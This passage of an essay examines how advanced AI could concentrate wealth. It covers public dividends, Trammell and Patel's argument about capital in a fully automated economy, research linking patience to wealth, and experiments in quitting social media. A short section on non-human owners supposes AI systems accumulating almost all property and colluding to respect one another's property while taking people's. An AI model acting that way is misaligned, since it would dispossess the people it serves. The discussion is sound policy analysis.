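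The outcome depends on which owners have power. If a single luxury producer decides policy, he chooses a basic income large enough for people to buy his product. If the government cannot collect enough tax to fund it, he prefers to restrict AI and keep skilled workers in paid jobs. If all the owners bid for influence, the producers of necessities win and there is no basic income. In the example, the tax that funds a basic income reduces total after-tax profits from $50 to $40 per worker, so the owners who oppose it can afford to outbid those who want it.

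The model therefore gives only weak grounds for relying on owners' self-interest. It also assumes that everyone still earns a wage from unskilled work, which might not be true once robots are good enough. And it leaves out the possibility of an economy in which owners mostly supply one another. Drago and Laine imagine companies and states trading land, energy and robots among themselves to gain territory or colonize Mars. Owners with such goals would not need the public as customers, and even an owner who did need them would choose the basic income that was best for his sales.

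### Public ownership and dividends

If AI profits replace wages, the obvious response is to make everyone an owner. Norway and Alaska have both turned oil into public wealth. Norway's fund invests abroad, and the government spends only about 3% of its value a year, through the ordinary budget. The fund is worth $300,000 per person, so this spending comes to about $9,000 each. Alaska also invests part of its oil revenue, but since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years.

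Norway's fund also owns shares in thousands of foreign companies, including some of the largest technology companies. This partly addresses Leicht's worry about countries with no frontier AI company to tax. Such a country could buy shares in foreign AI companies and receive part of the profits, although it would have little say in what the companies did and would depend on foreign governments to respect its property.

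California has so far only explored the idea. In May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order on "universal basic capital", which means giving everyone a stake in assets, either alongside cash payments or instead of them. Daily Bruin's *California's AI regulations could shift with November governor's race, experts say* (2026) reports that his three AI orders since 2023 direct state agencies to study the technology and its economic effects. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom's populist act*, notes that inequality caused by AI is a popular issue for the presidential campaign Newsom is expected to run in 2028. This may bring the idea more attention.

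A public stake would have to be enormous to replace wages. Suppose the US public owned 10% of AI companies worth $10 trillion in total, and the stake paid out 4% a year. That $1 trillion stake would pay $40 billion a year, or about $118 for each of 340 million people. Even if the public owned the companies outright, each person would get only about $1,180 a year, similar to Alaska's dividend in a low year.

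If a modest living income is $20,000 a year, the payment from the 10% stake would have to grow 170-fold. The companies would then be worth $1,700 trillion, about nine times everything American households own today. This would take about 54 years if their value grew by 10% a year after inflation and dividends, or about 20 years at 30%. A 50% stake would need only 34-fold growth, which would take about 13 years at 30%. If AI halved the cost of living, $10,000 would be enough, and the companies would need to grow only half as much.

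A public stake would therefore replace wages only if AI made the economy vastly larger, or if the public owned much more than 10%. But a government that waited for proof of such growth would have to pay much more for its shares or take them from their owners. A small stake acquired early would cost less, and its value would grow with the companies.

Public ownership could also make the political problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who live on state payments lose influence over the state, which gains influence over them. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. Alaskans could at least vote against the politicians responsible. Citizens would be in a far weaker position if they depended on the payment for food and their government did not need their votes or their work. Ross also notes that an autocrat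 can use a state fund's savings to keep supporters loyal when a strong challenger appears.

Giving people shares in their own names would be safer, since a government can cut a payment more easily than it can confiscate millions of personal accounts. A democracy could also pay people a dividend and then tax part of it back, because the Indonesian experiment suggests that people who pay taxes watch officials more closely. But the tax would not make the government need their labor again, and the accounts would still depend on the courts for protection.

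The order of events in Norway therefore probably matters more than the design of its fund. Norwegians could already vote out their government when the oil money arrived, and they decided what to do with the money while the state still depended on their work. Americans are in a similar position in 2026, because their government still gets most of its revenue from people who work.

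## Patient investors in a fully automated economy

People who got no public dividend from AI companies could still buy shares and wait. The strongest economic argument that waiting would pay off is Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025). It concerns an economy in which machines can do every job, or at least offer a close substitute, so nearly all income comes from owning things. Trammell and Patel argue that, unless governments redistributed wealth, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when this economy began, or to their heirs, and that those who saved most would end up with the most.

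Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more of their income than other people and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

### Why saving by the rich has raised wages

Economists use "capital" for everything productive besides labor, from a barber's scissors to a chip factory. As long as machines need workers to run them, each extra machine adds less output than the last, just as a carpenter gains little from a third hammer. A rich family that invests more therefore lowers the return on everyone else's capital. It also raises wages, since better-equipped workers produce more and employers compete to hire them.

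Whether owners as a group gain depends on how far the return on capital falls. If capital doubles and the return drops from 10% to 4%, the owners' total income falls by a fifth, and workers get a larger share of a larger output. If the return drops only to 8%, the owners' income rises by 60%.

The size of the drop depends on how easily machines can take over workers' jobs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard model, if technology does not change, the ratio of capital income to labor income is proportional to

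(*K*/*L*)^(1 − 1/σ),

where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* is the number of workers. Take an economy in which owners get 40% of income, and let capital per worker grow fourfold. If σ is 0.5, the owners' share falls to about 14%. If σ is 2, it rises to about 57%. At exactly 1, it stays the same.

Most of the evidence puts σ below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found this result robust, at least for the United States. They also point out that inventors have mostly tried to save labor. If an economy had a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers. The focus on saving labor therefore suggests that robots have not been equivalent to workers. So workers got much of the benefit when rich families accumulated capital in the past.

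AI and robots that could do everything workers do would push σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, above 1. Extra robots would stay useful because they wouldn't need people to operate them. Wages might still be high in absolute terms, but capital income would grow faster, and capital's share of total income would approach 100%.

### The capital share in 2026

The capital share in developed countries has historically ranged from 20% to 40%. Trammell and Patel report a recent figure as high as 44% for American businesses outside farming, but the share for the whole economy is lower and has changed less over time. Patel's June 2026 labor share figure of roughly 60% leaves about 40% for capital, which is a fair estimate for the year.

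The recent rise in profits is weak evidence that machines are replacing workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* that profits at nonfinancial companies reached 15.2% of the value they added in the second quarter, close to the highest level since the Second World War. Morgan Stanley's economists attribute this to companies raising prices while their costs barely moved. The investment firm Apollo found that real wages since 2023 had grown 6.7 percentage points less in the 11 occupations that use AI most than in occupations that use it little, though employment had not fallen significantly. The slower wage growth is consistent with AI beginning to substitute for workers, but the affected workers are less than 4% of the labor force.

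### Who would start with the capital

The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). According to Trammell and Patel, it is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For publicly traded stock it is probably well over 0.9. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the stock that households hold, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half of the country owns 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all or owe more than they own.

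If every kind of property became equally productive, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 once all income came from capital. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher, because company shares would gain the most and poorer Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly ordinary houses that the very rich of the future would not want. Even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the coefficient might settle around 0.95. The highest income Gini ever recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

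So far, wages have let people without capital catch up. Young people save part of their pay for retirement, and poor countries have grown fast by giving their workers modern equipment. Neither would work if labor had little value. Countries' relative incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with. A child's prospects would depend on how much the parents owned per child and how much of it they passed on.

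Rich investors may also keep earning higher returns. Investigating a company before buying into it costs about the same for a thousand-dollar investment as for a billion-dollar one, so only large investors can afford to do it well. Between 1980 and 2010, the largest American university endowments earned the best returns, and Piketty attributed this to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

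Private companies' share of US corporate capital also rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, partly because more of a company's value now lies in secret technology that outsiders find hard to assess. Ordinary savers struggle to invest in private companies, and by the time they could buy Anthropic's stock, it was worth more than $1 trillion. Trammell and Patel accept that AI could help small investors by pooling their savings or valuing companies for them, but doubt that this would close the gap completely.

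### The most patient household in Ramsey and Becker

The Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed at the end of *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) that differences in patience alone could divide a society. He imagined families that live forever, each with its own constant discount rate. A family whose discount rate is below the interest rate saves, and its spending rises over time. A family whose discount rate is above the interest rate uses up its capital and then borrows as much as it can.

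Ramsey also assumed that above a certain income, which he called bliss, more money adds nothing to happiness, and that below a much lower income nobody can survive. The economy can reach equilibrium only when every patient family has reached bliss and every impatient one can cut its spending no further. His last sentence describes two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level."

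The economist Robert Becker later worked out a starker version in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980), in which there is no bliss and households cannot borrow against future wages. Suppose three households have discount rates of 2%, 5% and 20%. The most patient one keeps saving as long as capital returns more than 2%, which pushes the return down to 2%. At that return the other two prefer to spend what they have. In the long run the most patient household owns all the capital, even if its discount rate is only slightly lower than the next household's, and the others live on their wages.

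Both results depend on strong assumptions: households live forever or care about their descendants' spending as much as their own, their patience never changes, they never suffer bad luck, and everyone earns the same return. When Ramsey dropped the first assumption and supposed that people care nothing for their heirs, start work with no capital and spend all their savings before they die, patient people got richer for part of their lives, but no permanent class of owners formed.

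Impatient households in Becker's model have wages to fall back on, but people in Trammell and Patel's fully automated economy might not, which would make the outcome harsher. But it would be milder if extra capital no longer pushes the return down, because an impatient family with some capital could then keep getting richer forever, even as its share of the total shrinks toward zero.

### How long patience would take to win

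A family that lives entirely on its investments grows its wealth at a rate equal to its return multiplied by the share of income it saves. With a 10% return, its wealth grows by 9% a year if it saves 90% of its income and by 5% if it saves 50%. Under the assumptions economists most often make about how people discount the future and value extra spending, these saving rates correspond to discount rates of 1% and 5%.

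With continuous compounding, the ratio of the more patient family's wealth to the less patient family's grows by a factor of *e*^(0.04*t*) over *t* years, doubling about every 17 years. If the less patient family starts out a thousand times richer, the more patient one catches up after about 173 years.

Even this assumes that the patient family can afford to save 90% of its returns. At a 10% return, a family with $100,000 would earn $10,000 a year and have to live on $1,000. If a modest living costs $20,000 a year, a family without wages or a public dividend needs $200,000 to keep its wealth from shrinking, and $2 million to save 90% of its returns. A founder of Anthropic, whose stake was worth about $23 billion on the first day of trading, could save half of a 10% return and still spend more than $1 billion a year.

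The table gives the number of years that a family saving 90% would need to overtake a richer one, with both earning 10%.

| Richer family's head start | It saves 50% | It saves 80% | It saves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 58 | 230 | Never |
| 1,000 times | 173 | 691 | Never |
| 11,500 times (an Anthropic founder against $2 million) | 234 | 935 | Never |

Very rich people can save 80% or 90% of their income without noticing, and some do. A slightly higher return would also keep them ahead. If the richer family earned 12% and saved 80%, its wealth would grow by 9.6% a year, faster than the patient family's 9%.

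Willingness to take risks also matters. Trammell and Patel point to the Kelly rule, a formula for how much of one's wealth to put into a risky investment so that the wealth grows fastest in the long run. For a bet that doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it 40% of the time, the rule is to stake 20% of one's wealth each time, which gives average growth of about 2% per bet. Someone who stakes only 2% grows their wealth about a fifth as fast, and someone who stakes everything soon has nothing. If everyone has the same saving rate and the same opportunities, people who roughly follow the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

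A thrifty family that keeps its money in a savings account would therefore end up poorer than an equally thrifty family that owned volatile stocks. Trammell and Patel advise people who start out with little to take unusually large risks, but warn that such people will probably go bust. They expect the future to belong to people who start out richest, save the most, invest by something like the Kelly rule, and bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. Some demographers instead predict that it will belong to people who have many children.

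### Heirs who squander fortunes

Family fortunes have often ended because somebody spent them. Trammell and Patel argue that in a fully automated economy, spending would be the only limit on how large fortunes grow. A family that spent everything could not rebuild its fortune, because the heirs would have no wages to start from. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to make more use of trusts that pass wealth on without letting descendants spend it quickly. AI trustees might be better than people at sticking to such instructions.

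These losses matter even if they are rare. If a patient family has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, it has only about an 18% chance of keeping its wealth for the 173 years it needs to overcome a thousandfold head start. The richer family faces the same danger, so the patient family might overtake it much sooner, but only because one of the richer family's heirs was reckless.

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, build such losses into a model of automation. Every household is equally patient, but in each period it has the same chance of a "dissipation shock", after which it has only its wages. The return on wealth exceeds the households' discount rate by

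*p* × θ × α,

where *p* is the yearly rate of these shocks, θ measures how much people dislike uneven spending, and α is the capital share after depreciation. Automation raises α, so it raises the return, and fortunes that escape a shock grow faster.

In the basic version of the model, the capital share also determines how unequal wealth becomes. If future wages count as part of a household's wealth, the richest 1% of households with the same wage own about 6% of the total when the capital share is 40%, and about 40% when it is 80%. These households are all equally patient, and the richest are the ones who have gone longest without a disaster, so high inequality is not evidence that the richest had more self-control.

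Using a fuller version of the model, Moll and colleagues estimate that automation of routine jobs since 1980 can explain about three-quarters of the increase in inequality among top American incomes. The mechanism that Trammell and Patel expect may therefore already be operating on a smaller scale.

### Machines that go out of date

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that capital's share of income would reach 100%. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he writes that this could happen in only two ways. Either machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in which people had a comparative advantage, or capital would have to grow without limit, which requires every additional machine to earn enough to repay its owner, however many machines already exist.

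Fast progress makes it harder for investors to keep accumulating capital because it makes machines obsolete. If an AI chip loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return for waiting, the chip has to earn 33% a year to be worth buying. If the return on new machines falls below that level, investors stop adding to the total stock. Capital's share of income might then settle at 70% or 80%, with the rest going to workers. Even if machines lasted forever, shortages of land or energy could limit accumulation.

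Albrecht is right that Trammell and Patel move quickly from machines that substitute easily for workers to machines that replace them completely. An economy could spend decades in between, with work still available and wages worth taxing. But a limit on capital would not protect impatient savers. Becker's result applies to an economy with such a limit, where the return falls until only the most patient household wants to keep its capital. Albrecht's objection is therefore a reason for workers to hope for wages, but not for a larger share of the wealth.

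### Owners that are not human

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but rejects several of their unstated premises. People would have to remain in control, keep owning most of the capital, and invest sensibly while surrounded by far more capable minds. Governments would also have to respect private property forever and at any scale, even if a few families owned whole galaxies.

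If AI systems could own property, they would save a larger share of their income than any human family. An AI that needed no income for itself could reinvest its full 10% return, while the family that saves 90% of its return would grow its wealth by only 9%. The AI's wealth relative to the family's would double about every 69 years. Trammell and Patel's reasoning implies that AI systems would eventually own almost everything. Barring AI systems from owning property would prevent this, but Mowshowitz thinks it would make it hard for them to do business.

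Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, also expects the human share of capital to fall toward zero. Kulveit reasons that fast technological change constantly creates new kinds of capital, and that AI systems would identify the ones worth buying sooner than people would.

Property has also often changed hands by force. Mowshowitz notes that when a group owns a great deal but has lost its power, others commonly take its property. A state could do this, as Borretti predicts will happen with the shares of AI companies. So could AI systems that agreed to respect one another's property but not people's. A 1% yearly risk of expropriation would be as dangerous to a patient family as a 1% yearly risk of a reckless heir, and no trust could protect against it. The longer a plan takes to pay off, the more it depends on the law staying the same, so this risk is worst for the people with the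 least capital and the most patience.

### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, ideally worldwide. In the worked example, a 4% yearly tax on the faster-growing family's wealth would cut its growth from 9% to 5%, and the ratio between the two families' wealth would stop changing. They think redistribution would be easier in a democracy than it is today, because there would no longer be a need to reward hard work and people see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

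Capital could also leave a high-tax country more easily. Today it often needs skilled workers nearby, but a robot factory could operate almost anywhere, including in international waters or in space. If investors earn 5% a year and put all new investment into whichever of two countries has lower taxes, that country would have twice as much capital as the other in about ten years. At a 100% return, this would take no more than a year. A tax haven might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel admit that a tax every country enforces is only a "tenuous hope".

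Albrecht objects that even a worldwide tax would end up lowering wages instead of investors' returns. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they respond by spending their money instead of investing it. Companies then have less equipment, workers produce less, and wages fall until investors get the return they want. The easier it is for machines to replace workers, the more the capital stock shrinks.

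This conclusion depends on Albrecht's benchmark, in which savers supply any amount of capital at one fixed return and none below it. Moll and colleagues consider that assumption extreme. In their model people supply more capital only if the return rises, so owners would bear part of the tax. Albrecht's objection also weakens as wages disappear, because a tax cannot do much harm to wages that are already close to zero. Mowshowitz points out that if the economy had become vastly richer, even a very small tax could pay for a comfortable life for everyone. Albrecht's argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on a heavy capital tax while most people still work, but not a good reason to rule one out later.

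There are other ways to slow the growth of large fortunes:

- A flat tax on spending, with the proceeds shared out equally, would not discourage saving, because people would pay the same rate whenever they spent their money. It would not prevent wealth from concentrating either.
- A tax on large inheritances would probably discourage saving less than a tax on the living, since about half of what people leave behind is money they had meant to spend themselves. Mowshowitz replies that it would raise nothing if rich people stopped dying.
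- A minimum spending rule, like the one that makes American foundations pay out 5% of their assets each year, would limit the 90% saver's growth to 5% if the return were 10%. Mowshowitz thinks it would cause enormous waste, and that nobody could define what counts as spending.
- A tax on land and other natural resources would neither slow growth nor drive investment away. But these resources earn only about 5% of global income, too little to hold down inequality by themselves.

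Mowshowitz, like Scott Alexander, sees little harm in other people owning galaxies if everyone is well off, but he takes seriously the worry that wealth turns into political power. A tax could address this only if the public still had enough power to impose it.

Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep some power because they could still do great damage, for example with engineered viruses, even after the economy no longer depended on their work. Kulveit answers that viruses threaten people more than they threaten a government that runs on machines, and that a state with dangerous citizens has a reason to want fewer of them. Kulveit's argument is stronger. A threat to kill large numbers of people is a poor basis for a tax system, and voters would do better to pass the tax while the government still depends on their work.

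### Whether patient people get richer

Existing economies offer evidence that patient people tend to be wealthier, but less evidence about whether this would hold under full automation. *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (Epper, Fehr and colleagues, 2020) compared the patience of about 3,600 middle-aged Danes with their wealth in official records. Participants chose between smaller payments sooner and larger ones later, for real money. In each year from 2001 to 2015, the most patient third ranked six to seven percentiles higher in wealth among people of the same age than the least patient third. The average gap between the two groups was 215,000 kroner, or about $33,000. Patience predicted a person's wealth rank about as well as education did, and half as well as their parents' wealth.

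About three-quarters of the relationship between patience and wealth remained after Epper and colleagues accounted for 70 other factors, including education, income and parental wealth. The relationship also doesn't seem to exist simply because wealth makes people patient. In another group of Danes, survey answers about patience at ages 18 to 21 predicted wealth some thirty years later.

Patience made almost no difference to wealth among the poorest Danes, probably because people who have already borrowed all they can end up with the same low wealth however impatient they are. Near the top of the wealth distribution, its effect was about three times the average. The experiment also tested for present bias, a particular impatience for immediate rewards that economists often use to explain failures of self-control, such as scrolling past midnight. Present bias had no significant relationship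 with wealth, but choices about money may be a bad way to detect it, so this is only weak evidence against the forecast that self-control will decide who gets ahead.

Later research has not supported the reputation of the marshmallow test, the most famous evidence that self-control benefits people later in life. In the test, a small child can eat one treat now or wait for a bigger one. Benjamin, Laibson and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting mid-life capital formation with pre-school delay of gratification*, surveyed 113 of the original children from Stanford University's nursery school, by then about 46 years old on average. How long they had waited as preschoolers was almost uncorrelated with 11 outcomes such as net worth, income and saving (average correlation 0.02). An index that combined waiting time with ratings of their self-regulation at ages 17, 27 and 37 had an average correlation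 of 0.19, which is still weak and accounts for about 4% of the differences between people.

Those children came from an unusually privileged group, but a broader sample gave a similar result. *Delay of gratification and adult outcomes* (Sperber, Vandell and colleagues, 2024) followed 702 Americans who took a shorter version of the test at four and a half. At 26, those who had waited longer had somewhat more education, but nearly all the links between waiting and adult outcomes disappeared once the researchers accounted for family background and early abilities. The paper also describes long-running research in Dunedin, New Zealand, where ratings of children's self-control across many kinds of behavior did predict adult health, wealth and crime, even after allowing for intelligence and social class. Lasting habits seem to matter more than how long a child waits in a single test.

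Poverty may also make people impatient. *Individual differences in decision-making* reports that older people in England's most deprived areas were more likely than those in the least deprived areas to prefer smaller, earlier rewards, even after allowing for education and cognitive ability. *The globalizability of temporal discounting* found that people in more unequal countries were somewhat more impatient, though patience varied far more within countries than between them.

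Some experimental evidence suggests that a shortage of money makes people less patient. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes an experiment in which people who were led to believe that they earned less than their peers became more impatient than people who believed that they earned about the same. *Stuck in Time* also links a sudden loss of income to a narrower focus on the present. Merely thinking about poverty does not seem to have this effect, since *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting* found no change in repeated experiments. If real losses do make people less patient, workers who lost their wages to AI would become worse at saving just as their families came to depend on savings.

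### Patience and social media

The forecast about people who opt out also depends on a link between avoiding engagement-driven media and being patient with money. Schulz van Endert and Mohr (2020), in *Likes and impulsivity*, collected usage data from 101 people's smartphones rather than asking them to recall their use. People who spent more time on their phones were more likely to choose a smaller payment now over a larger one later, and use of social media and gaming apps also predicted this preference. Walton, Moss and colleagues (2024) reported a link between social media use and the discounting of later rewards among 120 adults aged 55 and over. *Neurocognitive function among individuals with problematic social media use* found greater impatience among excessive users, although 80% of its participants were women and its definition of excessive use was lenient.

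These studies are small and correlational. Heavy use might make people impatient, impatient people might be drawn to their phones, or something else, such as stress or a low income, might cause both. No study appears to have tested whether people who avoid engagement-driven media go on to save more or become richer. Even if quitting moved someone from the least patient third to the most patient third, the Danish results suggest a gain of only six or seven percentiles, much less than the advantage of having rich parents.

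## Experiments in leaving social media, and Australia's age limit

In several large experiments, researchers have had people give up Facebook, Instagram or mobile internet and compared them with people who did not. On average, those who stopped felt slightly better. These experiments are better evidence than comparisons of heavy and light users, who differ in many other ways.

### How people felt after quitting

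In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned some of 2,897 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left spent less time online and more time seeing family and friends and watching television alone. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarized. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

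*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, conducted before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a random 27% of users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one, so the trial measured the effect of five extra weeks. Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested.

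For comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy improve well-being by about 0.27 standard deviations on average. Women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 standard deviations, more than other Instagram users, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. Meta employees took part in the study, though the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

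In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) tested a more drastic change. They recruited 467 people who agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks, though they could still call, text and use other computers. One group did this in the first two weeks and the other in the next two. In the first group, daily phone use fell from 314 minutes to 161. Across both groups, well-being improved by 0.45 standard deviations, mental health by 0.56 and performance on an attention test by 0.23. The gain in attention was about as large as the normal decline over ten years of aging.

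These effects look far larger than those of quitting Facebook, but part of the difference comes from the units. Castelo and colleagues divided the average improvement by how much the improvement varied from person to person. The Facebook trials divided it by how much people's scores varied. If scores are equally spread out before and after, the conversion is

*d* = *d*<sub>z</sub> × √(2(1 − *r*)),

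where *d*<sub>z</sub> is Castelo's measure, *d* is the more usual one and *r* is the correlation between a person's scores before and after. If *r* were 0.8, a well-being effect of 0.45 would become about 0.28.

Participants rated how they felt at that moment in reply to text messages, which allows a more direct comparison. People with the block averaged 6.62 on a ten-point scale, and people still waiting for it averaged 6.02, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. So blocking all mobile internet probably helps more than leaving one platform. But the participants knew when the block was on, and some may have felt better because they expected to. Expectation is less likely to explain the attention scores, and so is practice, since the waiting group took the same test and did not improve.

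### What an hour a day is worth

An hour a day is 365 hours a year, or about nine 40-hour working weeks. Someone who earned $20 for each of those hours and invested it all at 5% after inflation would have about $880,000 after 40 years, before tax. On this arithmetic, people who opt out could end up much wealthier than people who don't.

But most people who quit a platform do not get the hour back. In the 2020 trial, software on some participants' phones recorded which apps they used. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only nine fewer minutes on their phones overall, because they switched to other apps. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it but used their phones about as much as before. Nine minutes a day is 55 hours a year, which comes to about $130,000 by the same calculation. The 2018 trial found a bigger shift toward offline life, but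 it relied on participants' own reports of how they spent their time.

Blocking the mobile internet freed much more time because it left fewer substitutes. Castelo's participants spent more time seeing people in person, exercising and being outdoors. This may partly explain why they felt better, but it earned them no money. Two weeks after the first group's block ended, its members still used their phones 49 minutes a day less than at the start. The experiment ended then, so it cannot show whether the change lasted.

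None of these trials measured earnings, saving or wealth. Better concentration might make someone more productive, but an employer would have to notice the difference and pay for it, which could take years. The trials also tested Facebook and Instagram as they were in 2018 and 2020. If AI makes entertainment much harder to resist, people who refuse it may gain more than these participants did.

The value of a free hour also depends on wages. In the fully automated economy that Trammell and Patel describe, people who quit social media would have more free time but no extra money to invest.

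### How much social media use people regret

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021, *Digital Addiction*) ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults in 2020 to find out how much social media use comes from poor self-control. An app recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Some participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they still used these apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. This suggests that social media use is partly a habit that weakens when people cut back.

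Other participants received a tool for setting daily time limits that took effect the next day. Without being paid to, 89% used it, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. They would have no reason to pay for it if they could already stop when they meant to.

From these results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, an average of 48 minutes a day, or about seven working weeks a year. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary, reports that self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. If AI does divide people by self-control, the gap between these groups is a better guide to the result than the average.

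The same summary puts the cost of this overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $80 a year. That is small next to the value people get from social media, and hard to reconcile with the idea of a ruined underclass. However, the estimate relies on people's own choices about their time, so it would miss any career damage they did not foresee. Participants also consistently underestimated their future phone use.

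The experiment took place before short videos spread to most platforms. The researchers guided people through setting their limits, and a tool hidden in a settings menu would presumably have achieved less. Participants also said they saved too little for retirement, but these averages cannot show whether the same people struggle with both.

### Who manages to opt out

Even volunteers find it hard to disconnect. Of the 467 people who committed to blocking the internet on their phones for 14 days, 266 set up the app and only 119, about a quarter of the original group, kept the block on for at least ten days. Participants in the Facebook and Instagram trial were unusual too, since fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed it.

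Voluntary abstention would widen class differences if rich and educated people found it easier to opt out. The trials provide only weak evidence on whether they do. People without a college degree seemed to benefit more from leaving Facebook, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.058). When Allcott, Gentzkow and Song adjusted their sample to resemble the American population, the estimated effect of self-control problems rose. Underrepresented groups therefore seem to struggle more with self-control, though the adjustment does not show whether income or education is the reason.

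Education made no difference to who completed all of Castelo's surveys, but those who dropped out had started with worse mental health and weaker attention. This could still produce a class gap if poorer people tend to start with worse mental health. In the Facebook and Instagram trial, people who earned less than $50,000 began with an emotional state 0.16 standard deviations worse than that of people who earned between $50,000 and $100,000. That difference is more than twice the benefit of leaving Facebook.

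The price of software is unlikely to be the obstacle, since even the $4.20 participants offered for three weeks is only $73 a year. Rich parents can buy more expensive help, such as childcare, sports clubs or a school that restricts devices. A parent who works evenings has fewer ways to keep a child away from a phone.

City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* (May 2026) argues that a basic income funded by taxes on AI would create an underclass by paying people not to work. It uses "underclass" in the sense common in the 1980s, for people who live on welfare although they could work, often amid crime and drug abuse. According to the essay, small cash payments reduce work slightly and larger programs reduce it more. The essay rejects the prediction that AI will leave most people unemployable.

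The essay does not mention social media. One reader expected from the title that it would describe people addicted to AI-made entertainment, who would form an "underclass based on discipline levels". That is close to the forecast about self-control, but the essay offers no evidence for it.

Its argument about welfare is strongest while employers still need workers. If machines did nearly all the work, a payment that discouraged people from working would do the economy very little harm, but it could still affect how people live. Someone with no job to get up for has less reason to stop scrolling at midnight. The trials were not designed to study people whose work had disappeared, so they cannot show how such a person would cope.

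### The cost of refusing AI at work

Unlike leaving social media, refusing AI tools at work leaves a person with less time. If an AI assistant would save an employee half an hour on each of 230 working days, she loses 115 hours a year by refusing it. That is nearly a third of the 365 hours she would gain by giving up an hour of feeds every day, provided she didn't spend that hour on something else on a screen.

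This may also cost her money, depending on who benefits from the faster work. Apollo's wage figures suggest that workers have not kept all the gain, because real pay grew more slowly in the occupations that use AI most. But those figures compare occupations, and someone who refuses AI competes mainly with people in her own occupation. If AI halves the price of a translation, a translator who works without it earns the lower price and still takes as long as before. An employee on a fixed salary might not lose anything until her next review or a round of layoffs.

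Refusing to use AI can still make sense for someone who is learning. In Anthropic's experiment, junior engineers who relied on AI understood their work less. Over a career, that loss of skill could matter more than the minutes saved, if employers still pay for the skill.

### Why it is hard to leave alone

People who want to use social media less may stay because their friends do. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied this in experiments with American college students, using real payments.

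Economists usually value a free product by asking how much money people would accept to give it up. By this measure, TikTok and Instagram benefited the students. But the measure assumes that everyone else stays on the platform, so it counts the pain of being left out as a benefit of the product. When the researchers accounted for the harm the platforms do to people who are not on them, the total effect on the students was negative. Many active users would have preferred a world without the platform and would pay for everyone to leave it. Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* reports that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were worse off because the platforms existed.

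Both answers can be rational. Suppose a student values a month in a world without TikTok at $0. She values a month on TikTok with her friends at −$20, because it wastes her time, and a month off TikTok while her friends are on it at −$60, because she misses what they talk about. She would want $40 to leave by herself, but she would pay $20 for everyone to leave.

Self-control does not help her, since she would be worse off if she left alone. She needs her friends to leave too, so small groups can succeed where individuals fail. Wait Until 8th, an American pledge to withhold smartphones until the end of eighth grade, takes effect only after ten families in the same grade and school have signed. More than 145,000 families have joined. In the McCombs School of Business article *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*, Adrian Ward, one of Castelo's co-authors, said that a workplace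 could vote on whether to block mobile internet. This advantage is even stronger in religious communities that limit technology together.

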